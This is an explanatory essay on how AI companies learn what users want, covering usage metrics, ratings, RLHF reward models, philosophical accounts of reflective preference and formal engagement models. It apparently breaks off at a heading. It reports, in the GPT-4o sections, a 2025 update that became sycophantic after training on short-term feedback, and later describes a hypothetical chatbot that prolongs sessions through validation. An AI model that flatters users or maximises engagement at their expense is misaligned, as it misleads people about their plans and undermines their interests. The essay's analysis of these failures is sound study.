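# Finding out what users want from an AI assistant on reflection, when their answers depend on how they are asked

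## How an AI company learns what its users want

An AI assistant is a product that answers people's requests using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to carry on a conversation. Companies change their assistants several times a year, and each time they have to decide whether users want more warmth or more bluntness, and whether they want a second opinion or just what they asked for. To find out, companies look at how people use the product and what people say when asked. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread, and they often conflict.

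Suppose a company surveys its users about how the assistant should treat their plans. If it asks "Should the assistant tell you plainly when it thinks your plan is a mistake?", most users may say yes. If it asks "Should the assistant support your decisions without questioning them?", many of the same users may also say yes. They can be sincere both times, because the wording of a question can change the answer. But the assistant can't always follow both answers. If one of these users says she is putting her savings into a café, and the assistant notices a problem in her figures, it has to either mention the problem or keep quiet.

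Two kinds of company influence that choice. The *developer* trains the AI model, and the *operator* runs the product and asks its users the questions. OpenAI is both for its assistant ChatGPT, while many smaller firms operate products on a model they rent from a developer.

### The signals

An operator has roughly six ways of finding out what its users want.

| Signal | What the user does | What the operator records | What it feeds |
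|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent and return visits | Opens the assistant, chats, leaves, comes back | Length of sessions; daily, weekly and monthly returns | Launch decisions, growth targets, published usage figures |
| Thumbs up or down | Clicks a verdict on one reply | The reply and the verdict | Training; trials of a new version |
| Choice between two responses | Reads two replies to one request and picks one | Both replies and the winner | Training; trials of a new version; public leaderboards |
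| Survey | Answers fixed questions | The chosen options | Research on the product's effects, design, public claims |
| Interview | Talks at some length in their own words | A transcript, and the themes that analysts find in it | Research, design, public claims |
| Written settings | Picks a personality or writes standing instructions | The setting | The replies that this user gets; the design of defaults |

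OpenAI gives return visits a lot of weight. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes a return as a sign that they found the product useful. But people also return out of habit or loneliness. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which drew on survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab warns that these correlations are not causal. Unhappy people may simply chat more, but even then, a return visit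 is poor evidence that ChatGPT left the user better off.

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and choices between two responses are closer to an opinion. Operators collect them during everyday use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that whether operators use them to train later models or only to compare existing ones varies by product. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses to choose between millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained its model GPT-4o on a distillation of the results. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning, so users were mostly rewarding something other than ability in those areas.

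Companies also use choices of this kind to support public claims. The public leaderboard LM Arena ranks models by which of two outputs its visitors prefer, and Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the company should be at the top of it. Companies use usage records in a similar way. OpenAI has published a breakdown of what people use ChatGPT for, with about 30% of consumer use related to work, and on that basis describes the product as a driver of value in daily life. Message counts can establish the 30% figure but not whether the product creates that value.

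In April 2025, OpenAI used several of these signals to decide whether to release a new version of GPT-4o. It ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their records with everyone else's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. However, some in-house testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update, but withdrew it within days as sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered and agreed with people at the expense of good advice.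 For example, when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the assistant replied that it had potential.

Interviews used to be too slow and expensive for a company with millions of users. Anthropic (2025) got round this by having its assistant, Claude, conduct them. Its tool drafts an interview plan, which researchers edit, then talks with each person for 10 to 15 minutes and helps a researcher to analyse the transcripts. In the first trial it interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. Anthropic then invited its own users to take part, and told them that it would publish the findings and use them to improve its models and services. Interviews let people raise subjects that a questionnaire would have left out. However, Anthropic notes that the participants knew they were talking about AI to an AI, which may have changed what they were willing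 to say.

Settings are the most direct of the six signals. By late 2025, ChatGPT users could choose among personalities that included "candid" and "friendly". Someone who picks "candid" has answered a version of the question about her café at a time she chose, and her answer affects the replies she gets afterwards. But a user who never opens the menu has expressed no view about the options in it.

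### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Thumbs and choices can shape the model itself through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, worked out at OpenAI what became the standard recipe. They hired 40 contractors, had them write good answers to sample requests, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The part that depends on preferences came next:

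1. People compare responses. The model wrote several replies to the same request, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.
2. A *reward model* learns to predict the comparisons. This is a second model, which takes in a request and a reply and puts out a single number, the score.
3. The assistant trains against the reward model. It writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. No person has to judge these replies.

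In the usual version of the second step, which goes by the name Bradley–Terry, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

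The training data omits much of what the labellers had in mind. Lambert describes an early project in which labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, and the researchers then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training. He also notes that the winning reply only has to be better than the one beside it, not correct. The data never includes the reasons for a choice. If people pick the encouraging reply over the critical one more than half the time, the encouraging reply gets the higher score, even if the same people would have asked for plain speaking in a survey.

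Giving labellers instructions does not fully solve this. They often have to judge which reply is more "helpful", and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one labeller may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. On the café plan, the informative reply and the supportive reply could be opposites. Two labellers who want the same thing from an assistant might then vote for different replies, and the reward model would average their votes.

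RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes as also including training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. AI models now supply some of the comparisons too, though developers do not disclose how many. In its account of its 2025 training, OpenAI lists correctness, safety, conformity with its published rules and whether users like the answer among the things it rewards. The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

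### Stated and revealed, momentary and reflective

Economists distinguish a *stated preference*, which a person reports in answer to a question, from a *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from behaviour. Reports and behaviour can differ even on a simple matter of fact. In Anthropic's interviews, 65% of participants said AI's main role in their work was augmentative, meaning that they worked on tasks together with it, and 35% said that it mostly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of actual conversations with Claude, the split was much more even, with 47% of tasks classed as collaborative and 49% as automated. This difference does not show that the interviewees were flattering themselves. They were different people from the users in the records, and some probably used other assistants. Behaviour also needs as much interpretation as answers do, since a conversation that looks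 like pure delegation may precede an hour of rewriting that nobody recorded.

The distinction between momentary preferences and reflective values matters more for what a company ought to do. A *momentary preference* is what a person chooses, clicks or rates highly at the time. A *reflective value* is what the person would stand by after informed thought, though philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that takes. In its first statement on the April episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described the failure in nearly these terms, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

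It is tempting to lay one distinction on top of the other, so that clicks are momentary and answers to questions are reflective. They cross. When Anthropic's interviews ended, participants rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale, and 97.6% gave a five or higher. That is a stated preference, and about as momentary as a thumbs-up, since they gave it straight after a pleasant conversation about themselves. On the other side, some of the interviewees who were anxious about AI had set limits on their own use of it. One educator always made her lesson plans herself. Keeping to such a rule is behaviour, and so is setting a daily limit on an app, but both can express a considered view about how one wants to live, and both work against what the same person might click on a tired evening. (They need not. People also set limits in a fit of irritation and forget them by the weekend.)

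All 125 creative professionals in the same study said that they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many of them then admitted to moments in which the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% his own ideas. An operator with only the usage records would conclude that these customers were satisfied and were choosing to delegate more and more.

Suppose the user with the café plan has written in her settings that the assistant should point out flaws before it helps, but she then gives a thumbs-down to the first reply that does so. The operator has to know what led her to write the setting and to give the rating before deciding which should count for more, because both are things she did and their form alone doesn't settle it.

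### Who asks, who answers, who gains

The people who answer are often not the product's users. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. Anthropic recruited its first 1,250 interviewees on platforms where people take on small paid tasks, and warned that these interviewees may be more positive about AI, or more experienced with it, than workers in general. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users, but only from those who choose to give them.

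A company that asks users what they want usually has a stake in the answer, and when the developer and operator are separate companies, their stakes can differ. In 2020 the app Replika was offering AI companions built on OpenAI's language model. Many users fell in love with their companions, and when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed them to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Replika, the operator, had paying customers who clearly wanted the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that at OpenAI, the developer, some employees thought continuing to supply the model was risky, while others held that adults should be free to do as they like. The forum posts could be read both as evidence of what users wanted and as evidence that dependence now controlled what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

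When one company plays both roles, no independent party separates its findings about users from its income. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT really helps will stay subscribed for the long term. That is plausible for users who can tell whether they have been helped, but less so for those who mistake praise for help. In August 2025 the company released a model that validated people less, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A survey that found users wanted support would have suited that goal better than one that found they wanted candour.

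## What it means to want something on reflection

Someone has to decide what reflection involves before a survey can measure what users want on reflection. Philosophers and economists have worked on this since at least the 1970s, mostly in connection with free will and welfare. They agree that some of a person's wants represent her better than others, but they disagree about which ones. A company would need to collect different evidence depending on which account it used.

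### Five accounts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as the wish not to crave the drug. Frankfurt gave most weight to cases in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. His example is an addict who craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and who hopes he will act on the desire to stay off it. If he acts on the craving instead, he has in a sense acted against his own will.

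A company that followed Frankfurt would ask users about their wishes as well as the product. For example, it would ask which desire they would want to act on when they feel like being reassured but also want the truth. It would also count the rules people set for themselves as evidence, such as the educator's rule of always making her own lesson plans.

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should have authority over the rest. For example, someone may have picked up the wish to be tougher from a podcast last week. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, and then she has no need to ask about higher-order ones. That describes what endorsing a desire feels like, but it doesn't show that the endorsement was well informed.

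In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for a process in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Nobody argues with the person or praises one answer over another. Brandt expected desires based on false beliefs, or on attitudes absorbed from parents, to fade. A company could approximate this process by giving users the same facts on several occasions and recording which preferences remained at the end.

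In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) distinguished a person's *manifest preferences*, which are those shown in her behaviour, from her *true preferences*. Manifest preferences include any that come from factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. A company using this distinction would start with its records of users' behaviour and try to correct for these influences, for instance by comparing users who knew how the assistant's advice had turned out with similar users who didn't.

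Taken literally, Harsanyi's definition implies that the café owner would have no use for an assistant that pointed out the problem in her figures, because with all the relevant facts she would already know about it. Peter Railton's version avoids this. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would know this and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed self acts as an adviser, and what counts is what it would want the actual person to want, given that person's ignorance and weaknesses. The nearest a company can get to such an adviser is a user who has since learned how things went and can say what she would have wanted the assistant to do at the time.

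David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, combined Frankfurt's second-order desires with an ideal condition. To value something is to desire to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining as thoroughly as possible what it would be like. Knowing facts about blunt criticism, for example, isn't enough. A company could have the same people use a candid assistant for a month and a supportive one for a month, then ask which one they would want themselves to want. Lewis left room for people to differ even under ideal conditions, in which case an average over users would not describe any particular user.

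### Candour or support

Suppose the café owner's figures leave out a local tax, so she will run short of money in her fourth month. Late one evening, she asks the assistant to help her name the café. She would like to hear that the plan is good, but she also wishes she were someone who could take bad news about it, and she wants that second wish to take priority. On Frankfurt's account, the assistant should mention the tax now.

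Her better-informed self knows that she won't meet the landlord until next week and that she has twice abandoned a sound project after somebody criticised it late at night. That self might want her to have an encouraging evening and hear about the tax in the morning, when she could correct the figures in an hour. On Railton's account, the assistant should help with the name and raise the tax the next day.

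The accounts can also differ in the opposite direction. Another user has decided he doesn't want second opinions, and he is content to be someone who wants only support. But he is about to sign a lease that will cost him his savings. Frankfurt's account supports encouraging him, while his informed self would want someone to warn him.

An operator can get something like Frankfurt's answer from a settings page, but something like Railton's only from people who have seen what happened to their cafés. If the operator relied only on the settings page, the assistant would be candid with the woman and supportive with the man, and by Railton's standard it would have treated both of them wrongly. However, the assistant usually doesn't know that she gives up on projects when someone criticises them at night, so somebody has to guess what Railton's adviser would know. If the guess is wrong, she might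 never hear about a flaw in her figures.

### Whether anyone could reflect that well

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubted that any adviser could be as well informed as these accounts require. Often the only way to learn what a life is like is to live it, but an adviser who tries the candidate lives one after another will experience the later ones differently because of the earlier ones. In Sobel's example, part of what it is like to live an Amish life is not knowing the alternatives at first hand, so an adviser who has already tried them can't have that experience. One repair is to let the adviser forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel saw little reason to think that someone who recovered so many memories at once could rank the lives well.

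Connie Rosati (1995) made a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. What people can appreciate depends on their character, so to know several lives from the inside, the adviser would need several characters, some of which are incompatible. Even if she managed this, she would be so unlike the actual person that he might have no reason to listen to her.

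Railton's version partly answers the objection, because the adviser says what she wants for the actual person, not what she would enjoy herself. A company also doesn't need to compare whole lives to learn whether a café owner wants to hear about a tax. The owner could compare two conversations and their results, which most adults can take in. This reply works for advice about money, code or travel, where the person who judges the outcome is much the same as the person who asked. It works badly for AI companions, because a year with one may change what someone wants from other people, and then neither the user before that year nor the user after it is in a good position to speak for both.

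Even modest reflection has to take the facts in some order. J. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, pointed out that the same facts can be presented in words, pictures or other forms, and that people may respond differently to each. The instruction to represent the facts vividly doesn't specify which form to use. If the café owner reads about three cafés that failed and then three that flourished, she may end up more cautious than if she had read the same stories with the successes first. An operator could try several orders and trust only the conclusions that stay the same. In some cases every conclusion will change with the order, and the operator then has to accept that reflection gives no single answer.

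Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* (2018) makes this variation the starting point. Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, observes that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A short event brings others up: a friend asks something, an email arrives, or a television in the background shows something striking. He calls each possible event of this kind a hypothetical. It leads the person to think with some mental model M, which contains only a few features of the world, and to make a judgement J within it about which of two situations is better. In symbols,

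f(h) = (M, J)

where h is the hypothetical and f is the map from everything that might prompt the person, within a period of perhaps a week, to the models and judgements that would result. Each h has to be the first such prompt in the period, so that the map records the person's reactions before anyone has had much chance to change them.

For the café owner, one h might be a message from an old friend asking, "Remember when your brother laughed at your first business idea?" The model it brings up contains her confidence and her brother's laughter, and in that model support is better than criticism. Another h might be a letter from the bank about her savings account. It brings up a model that contains her balance and the date it reaches zero, and she judges that she would much rather know about any mistake. Neither prompt contains a falsehood, and she can reach either judgement without reasoning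 badly.

Armstrong expects f to contain many contradictions like this one, in which different wordings of a question trigger different models, or different judgements within the same model. The pattern of which prompts lead to which judgements is itself information about the person, so he does not conclude that the answers are noise. Some apparent contradictions may also be preferences that depend on circumstances. When a commenter objected that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, the suggested reply was to treat the preference as conditional. The café owner may likewise want support in the evening and candour in the morning without being inconsistent.

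Another reader asked whether hypotheticals uncover existing preferences or make the person pick one. Armstrong answered that it is a bit of both, and that unfamiliar questions should produce more contradictions than familiar ones. He set aside the worry that people might pick at random and then rationalise the choice, because he proposes that an AI system estimate the map without putting the questions to anyone. Operators can't set that worry aside, because they do put the questions to people. A user who has no view about candour may make one up while answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

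In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that much of behavioural economics treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell is supposed to cause inconsistent choices, and economists who could strip it away would find consistent preferences underneath. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no psychological evidence for such an inner agent. In one example, people in a cafeteria take more cake when it is at the front of the counter. A customer with perfect information and flawless logic might still want cake more when it is at the front. She has made no mistake to correct, so nothing in her reasoning shows which arrangement of the counter reveals her true preference.

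Daniel Hausman (2016) replied in *On the Econ Within* that economists can correct people's preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. That seems right when there is a mistake. If the café owner wants reassurance only because she thinks her figures are complete, telling her about the tax corrects a mistake in the ordinary sense. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right that correcting mistakes may not settle what someone prefers. Once she knows about the tax, her answer may still depend on whether the question mentions her brother or her bank balance. If a company then declares one answer to be her true preference, it has made part of that choice for her.

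### The case for taking choices as they come

Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that someone who claims to know what another person's "real" self wants can ignore what that person actually wants and call the result her freedom.

The warning applies to AI companies. A user knows what she chose, but she can't inspect the company's estimate of what she would have chosen with more information. People at the company decide which facts are relevant, how calm the user must be and when the reflection can stop. Each of these decisions can pull the result towards what the staff already think a sensible person would want. Staff who find AI companions sad, for example, may conclude that nobody would want one on reflection. A café owner who wants encouragement may not be confused about anything. She may have heard every objection from her family, know the odds, and want one place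 where nobody brings them up. The money and time she is spending are her own. If the company is wrong about her, it is probably also wrong about many other people, because they all use the same model.

Sugden's *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) turned this attitude into a standard for economics. Under this standard, arrangements are good for people to the extent that they can get whatever they may turn out to want and are willing to pay for, even if their preferences are inconsistent. Sugden imagines a person who treats her past, present and future choices as her own, whether or not they are consistent. If she chooses candour on Monday and support on Tuesday, no one needs to work out which choice reflects what she really wants.

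Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein start from the same inconsistent choices but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Nudge* (2008), they argue that whoever arranges a choice should try to make people better off, "as judged by themselves", while leaving every option open. For example, a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, so it may as well put fruit there if its customers would think themselves better off for it.

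An operator that followed Sugden would offer a candid assistant and a supportive one, make it easy to switch, and take no view on which the café owner should use. An operator that followed Thaler and Sunstein would offer the same two, but would also try to find out which one she would be glad to have as the default. The difference between these approaches matters a great deal for users who never open the settings menu.

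Sunstein has been questioned by Sugden about what "as judged by themselves" means, since the judgement can be the one people make now, the one they make afterwards or the one they would make with perfect self-control. Sunstein's 2018 reply, which has the phrase in its title, separated three situations. In the first, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it, as a navigation device does for a driver. In the second, they have a self-control problem that they would like help with. In the third, they would be content with whatever default they got, or the default shapes the preference by which they later judge it. Sunstein accepted that the standard doesn't give a single answer in this third situation. Many of users' preferences about an assistant's manner are probably of this kind. Someone who has used a warm assistant for a year may be glad of its warmth, but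 might have been equally glad of a plain-spoken one.

The case for taking users' choices as they come is strong when users can see the options and know roughly what follows from each. It is weaker for an AI assistant than for a cafeteria, for two reasons. First, some options depend on the assistant's reply. The café owner can't choose to correct figures she doesn't know are wrong, so an assistant that doesn't mention the tax takes that option away from her. Second, a user's choices can conflict, as a written setting and a thumbs-down can, so even a company that says it just gives people what they pick has to decide which choices to count.

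Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton (2024) propose a way round the dispute in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise the common assumption in AI research that human values can be represented as preferences and that an AI system should try to satisfy them. Preferences leave out the content of values, such as what someone means by being honest or kind, and a single scale of utility doesn't allow for the possibility that some goods can't be compared. They would have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on. For example, an accountant's job includes telling a client about a missing tax, whether or not the client enjoys hearing about it.

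For the café owner, this gives a clear result without any theory of her inner self. But accountants have had much longer than AI assistants to work out what their job requires. People also use the same assistant as an accountant, a tutor and a friend, sometimes within an hour, and a friend may be right to leave the tax until morning. Agreeing on standards for such a mixed role also means asking people what they want from it. Their answers will depend on the wording and on what they know, just as answers about personal preferences do, though it may help that they are thinking about a rule for everyone rather than what they want tonight.

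### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave and use it in training. Neither document commits to one of these theories, and different passages lean towards different ones.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* comes closest to the philosophers' vocabulary. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways that "a person would endorse on reflection". Relying on Claude for code is fine if the user doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Endorsement is Frankfurt's idea, and so is giving weight to the abilities users say they want. The word "would" makes the test hypothetical, like Harsanyi's and Railton's. But the test doesn't specify how much the person has to know or how long they have to think.

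Anthropic also distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. This is Harsanyi's correction on a small scale. Anthropic's position on autonomy is closer to Sugden's. Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

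For wellbeing, however, Anthropic has Claude look beyond the individual user and draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life. That wisdom treats flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. This approach is closer to Zhi-Xuan's role standards than to any account of a person's desires. Anthropic also hopes that people will leave their conversations feeling better off, but that would be a poor test on its own, since a flattering conversation may well have the same effect.

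OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) models the assistant on a conscientious employee, who may push back when a request goes against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. This is close to Thaler and Sunstein's position, which allows influencing people's choices but leaves them free to choose. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply covers regulation and competition, and a bad one begins with the ethics of selling tobacco. By that standard, the assistant should tell the café owner about the tax but not lecture her about risking her savings.

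OpenAI tells its assistant to infer the user's interests from the context. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant should assume that the user has the goals of an average, reasonable person and a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing. This assumption is mild, because evidence about the particular user overrides it. But the company still decided what users want before meeting them, which is what Berlin warned about.

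OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, also describes the company's aim as helping users "make their own best decisions", partly by giving critical feedback, which people had asked for. The word "own" fits Sugden's view and "best" fits Railton's, and the two can differ in the café owner's case. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue independently, because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

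OpenAI and Anthropic treat emotional reliance differently. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says the October 2025 revision of the Model Spec added a section that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither users nor operators can override that section, so a user who had thought it over and still wanted such reliance could not switch the rule off. Anthropic's wording makes the user's endorsement the test. OpenAI's rule protects people whose dependence has affected their judgement, but it also overrules some who know what they are doing. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since, most recently in August 2026, when the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits.

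We can't tell from a company's published aims which evidence it acts on from week to week. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time its model GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer at the two lower settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Harsanyi would call that a manifest preference. Users might still choose speed if they knew how much accuracy they lost, but their impatience doesn't show whether they would. OpenAI did let users choose longer thinking, the part of the decision Sugden would approve of.

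### A working definition

No company can consult a fully informed version of its users, and it should not assume that every user has a hidden consistent preference waiting for someone to find it. But the accounts and the objections to them suggest four things that a company can check. A preference counts as a reflective value to the extent that it is:

- stable over time, so that the person gives the same answer some weeks later, unless she has learned something relevant in between;
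- robust to equivalent wording, so that her answer doesn't depend on which of several fair versions of the question she happened to get;
- informed about consequences, so that she knows, from experience or from accurate information, what each option tends to lead to;
- endorsed by the person, so that when the company shows her its conclusion about what she wants, she accepts it as hers and could have rejected it.

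A want can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Frankfurt's addict may crave the drug every day, however anyone words the question, and know exactly what it does to him. His craving meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, endorsement. A user who has just heard a stirring talk about honesty may wholeheartedly endorse candour but lose interest by the end of the month. Requiring endorsement also gives the user some protection against a company that has decided what she ought to want, provided that the company asks her fairly and accepts a refusal.

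If someone's answer keeps changing between equivalent wordings of the question even after she has the facts, she has no settled preference. The company will still need a default for her, but it can't claim that she asked for it. A person may also have reflective values about some things but not others. The café owner might meet all four conditions for candour about her figures and none for candour about the name.

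## Ratings in the moment and judgements afterwards

An operator records most of its data about users before they know how things turned out. The café owner closes the chat or clicks a thumbs up or down months before her tax bill arrives. The operator can ask her again later, which works for some mistakes but not for those where the conversation itself has changed how she judges it.

### Time spent

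Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest has eaten. Similarly, the platform in their model aims to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay.

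The model describes each user as two decision-makers. System 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's actual ones. The user sees a sequence of items, such as posts or videos, and for an assistant we can treat each reply as an item. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the product in the first place, taking system 1's habits into account.

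The model has four parameters:

- v̄ is the average value to system 2 of an item, for as long as system 2 still wants more.
- W is what system 2 would get from spending the same time on something else.
- q is the content's *span*, the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue. Once system 2 is done, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the content's *moreishness*, the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and carries the user on to the next one.

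A session starts with a phase in which system 2 is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v̄ − W more than the alternative. When system 2 is done, the user still can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives the expected session length T and the expected utility S:

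T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform, so S and T are both zero. Moreishness raises T but lowers S, and the platform observes only T.

Suppose the café owner is using an assistant to choose a name, with W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.9. She wants ten replies on average and gains half a unit from each. The operator then tries a series of versions, each ending more of its replies than the last with a tempting offer, such as ten further names in the style of a Paris bistro. The offers make it harder for her to stop but don't improve the replies, so p rises and nothing else changes.

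| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in replies | Her long-run utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, her sessions get 40% longer and her utility falls by 80%. An operator that used session length to measure satisfaction would see steady improvement until p passed five-sixths, when she would quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles the behavior of people who are among a platform's heaviest users and then announce that they are deleting their accounts.

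Avoiding everything tempting would also be a mistake, because replies that appeal to system 1 are often better. Suppose that v̄ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 rise in p. Her utility then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where the average session is 11 replies, and falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where the average is 18.6. Session length is therefore a good guide to her utility only up to the peak, and the session data don't show where the peak is. A well-meaning outsider with the same data, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders a feed, would have the same difficulty.

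The model partly supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. Since system 2 decides whether to open the product, a return implies that the user expects the visit to be worth something, but it doesn't show how much. At p = 0.8 the café owner comes back as reliably as she did at p = 0, though she gets only a fifth of the benefit. This reading of a return also assumes that system 2 makes the decision and has a fair idea of what a visit will be like. That may not be true of someone who opens the app out of loneliness, or who started using it last week.

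Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that only the preferences of the long-run self, system 2, count. Sugden, who wanted arrangements to give people whatever they may turn out to want, would ask why the preferences of the self that enjoys the eleventh name don't count too. Kleinberg and colleagues don't defend their assumption, so their result shows that time spent can diverge from what system 2 wants, but not that system 2 should have authority.

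A user who knows that she overuses a product might try to teach it better habits by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how patient she would have to be. In the model, her deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and her impulsive system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm offers whatever it predicts will keep users engaged longest, and it infers what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses. One example is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode prolongs conversations by validating the client, even if this delays her progress.

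To get a more useful mode, the client has to turn the affirming one down, and each refusal costs her the comfort it would have given. Where enough other users are happy with affirmation, refusing pays only if she looks far enough ahead. Let r(useful) and r(affirming) be the rewards she gets from the two modes. The number of interactions over which she plans has to exceed

r(useful) / (r(useful) − r(affirming))

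If the useful mode is worth 10 to her and the affirming mode is worth 5, she needs to look 2 interactions ahead, but if the affirming mode is worth 9, she needs to look 10 ahead. So she has to plan furthest ahead when the affirming mode is nearly as good as the useful one. A client who plans over a shorter period will engage fully with the affirming mode, and the algorithm will keep offering it.

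A button can reduce the burden on the user. Shirali lets her signal that she doesn't want more of the same with a little extra effort, such as a click, so she no longer has to refuse outright. Suppose affirming sessions last twice as long as useful ones, the rewards are 10 and 9, and the click takes 0.5 off her reward. With the button, she needs to plan 6 interactions ahead instead of 10.

Chat products already have such a button, the thumbs-down. But Shirali's algorithm is given users' strategies, which determine what a click means, whereas an operator has to guess. And if the operator uses ratings to train one model for everybody, the user who clicks makes the effort and other people get most of the benefit.

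### The GPT-4o update

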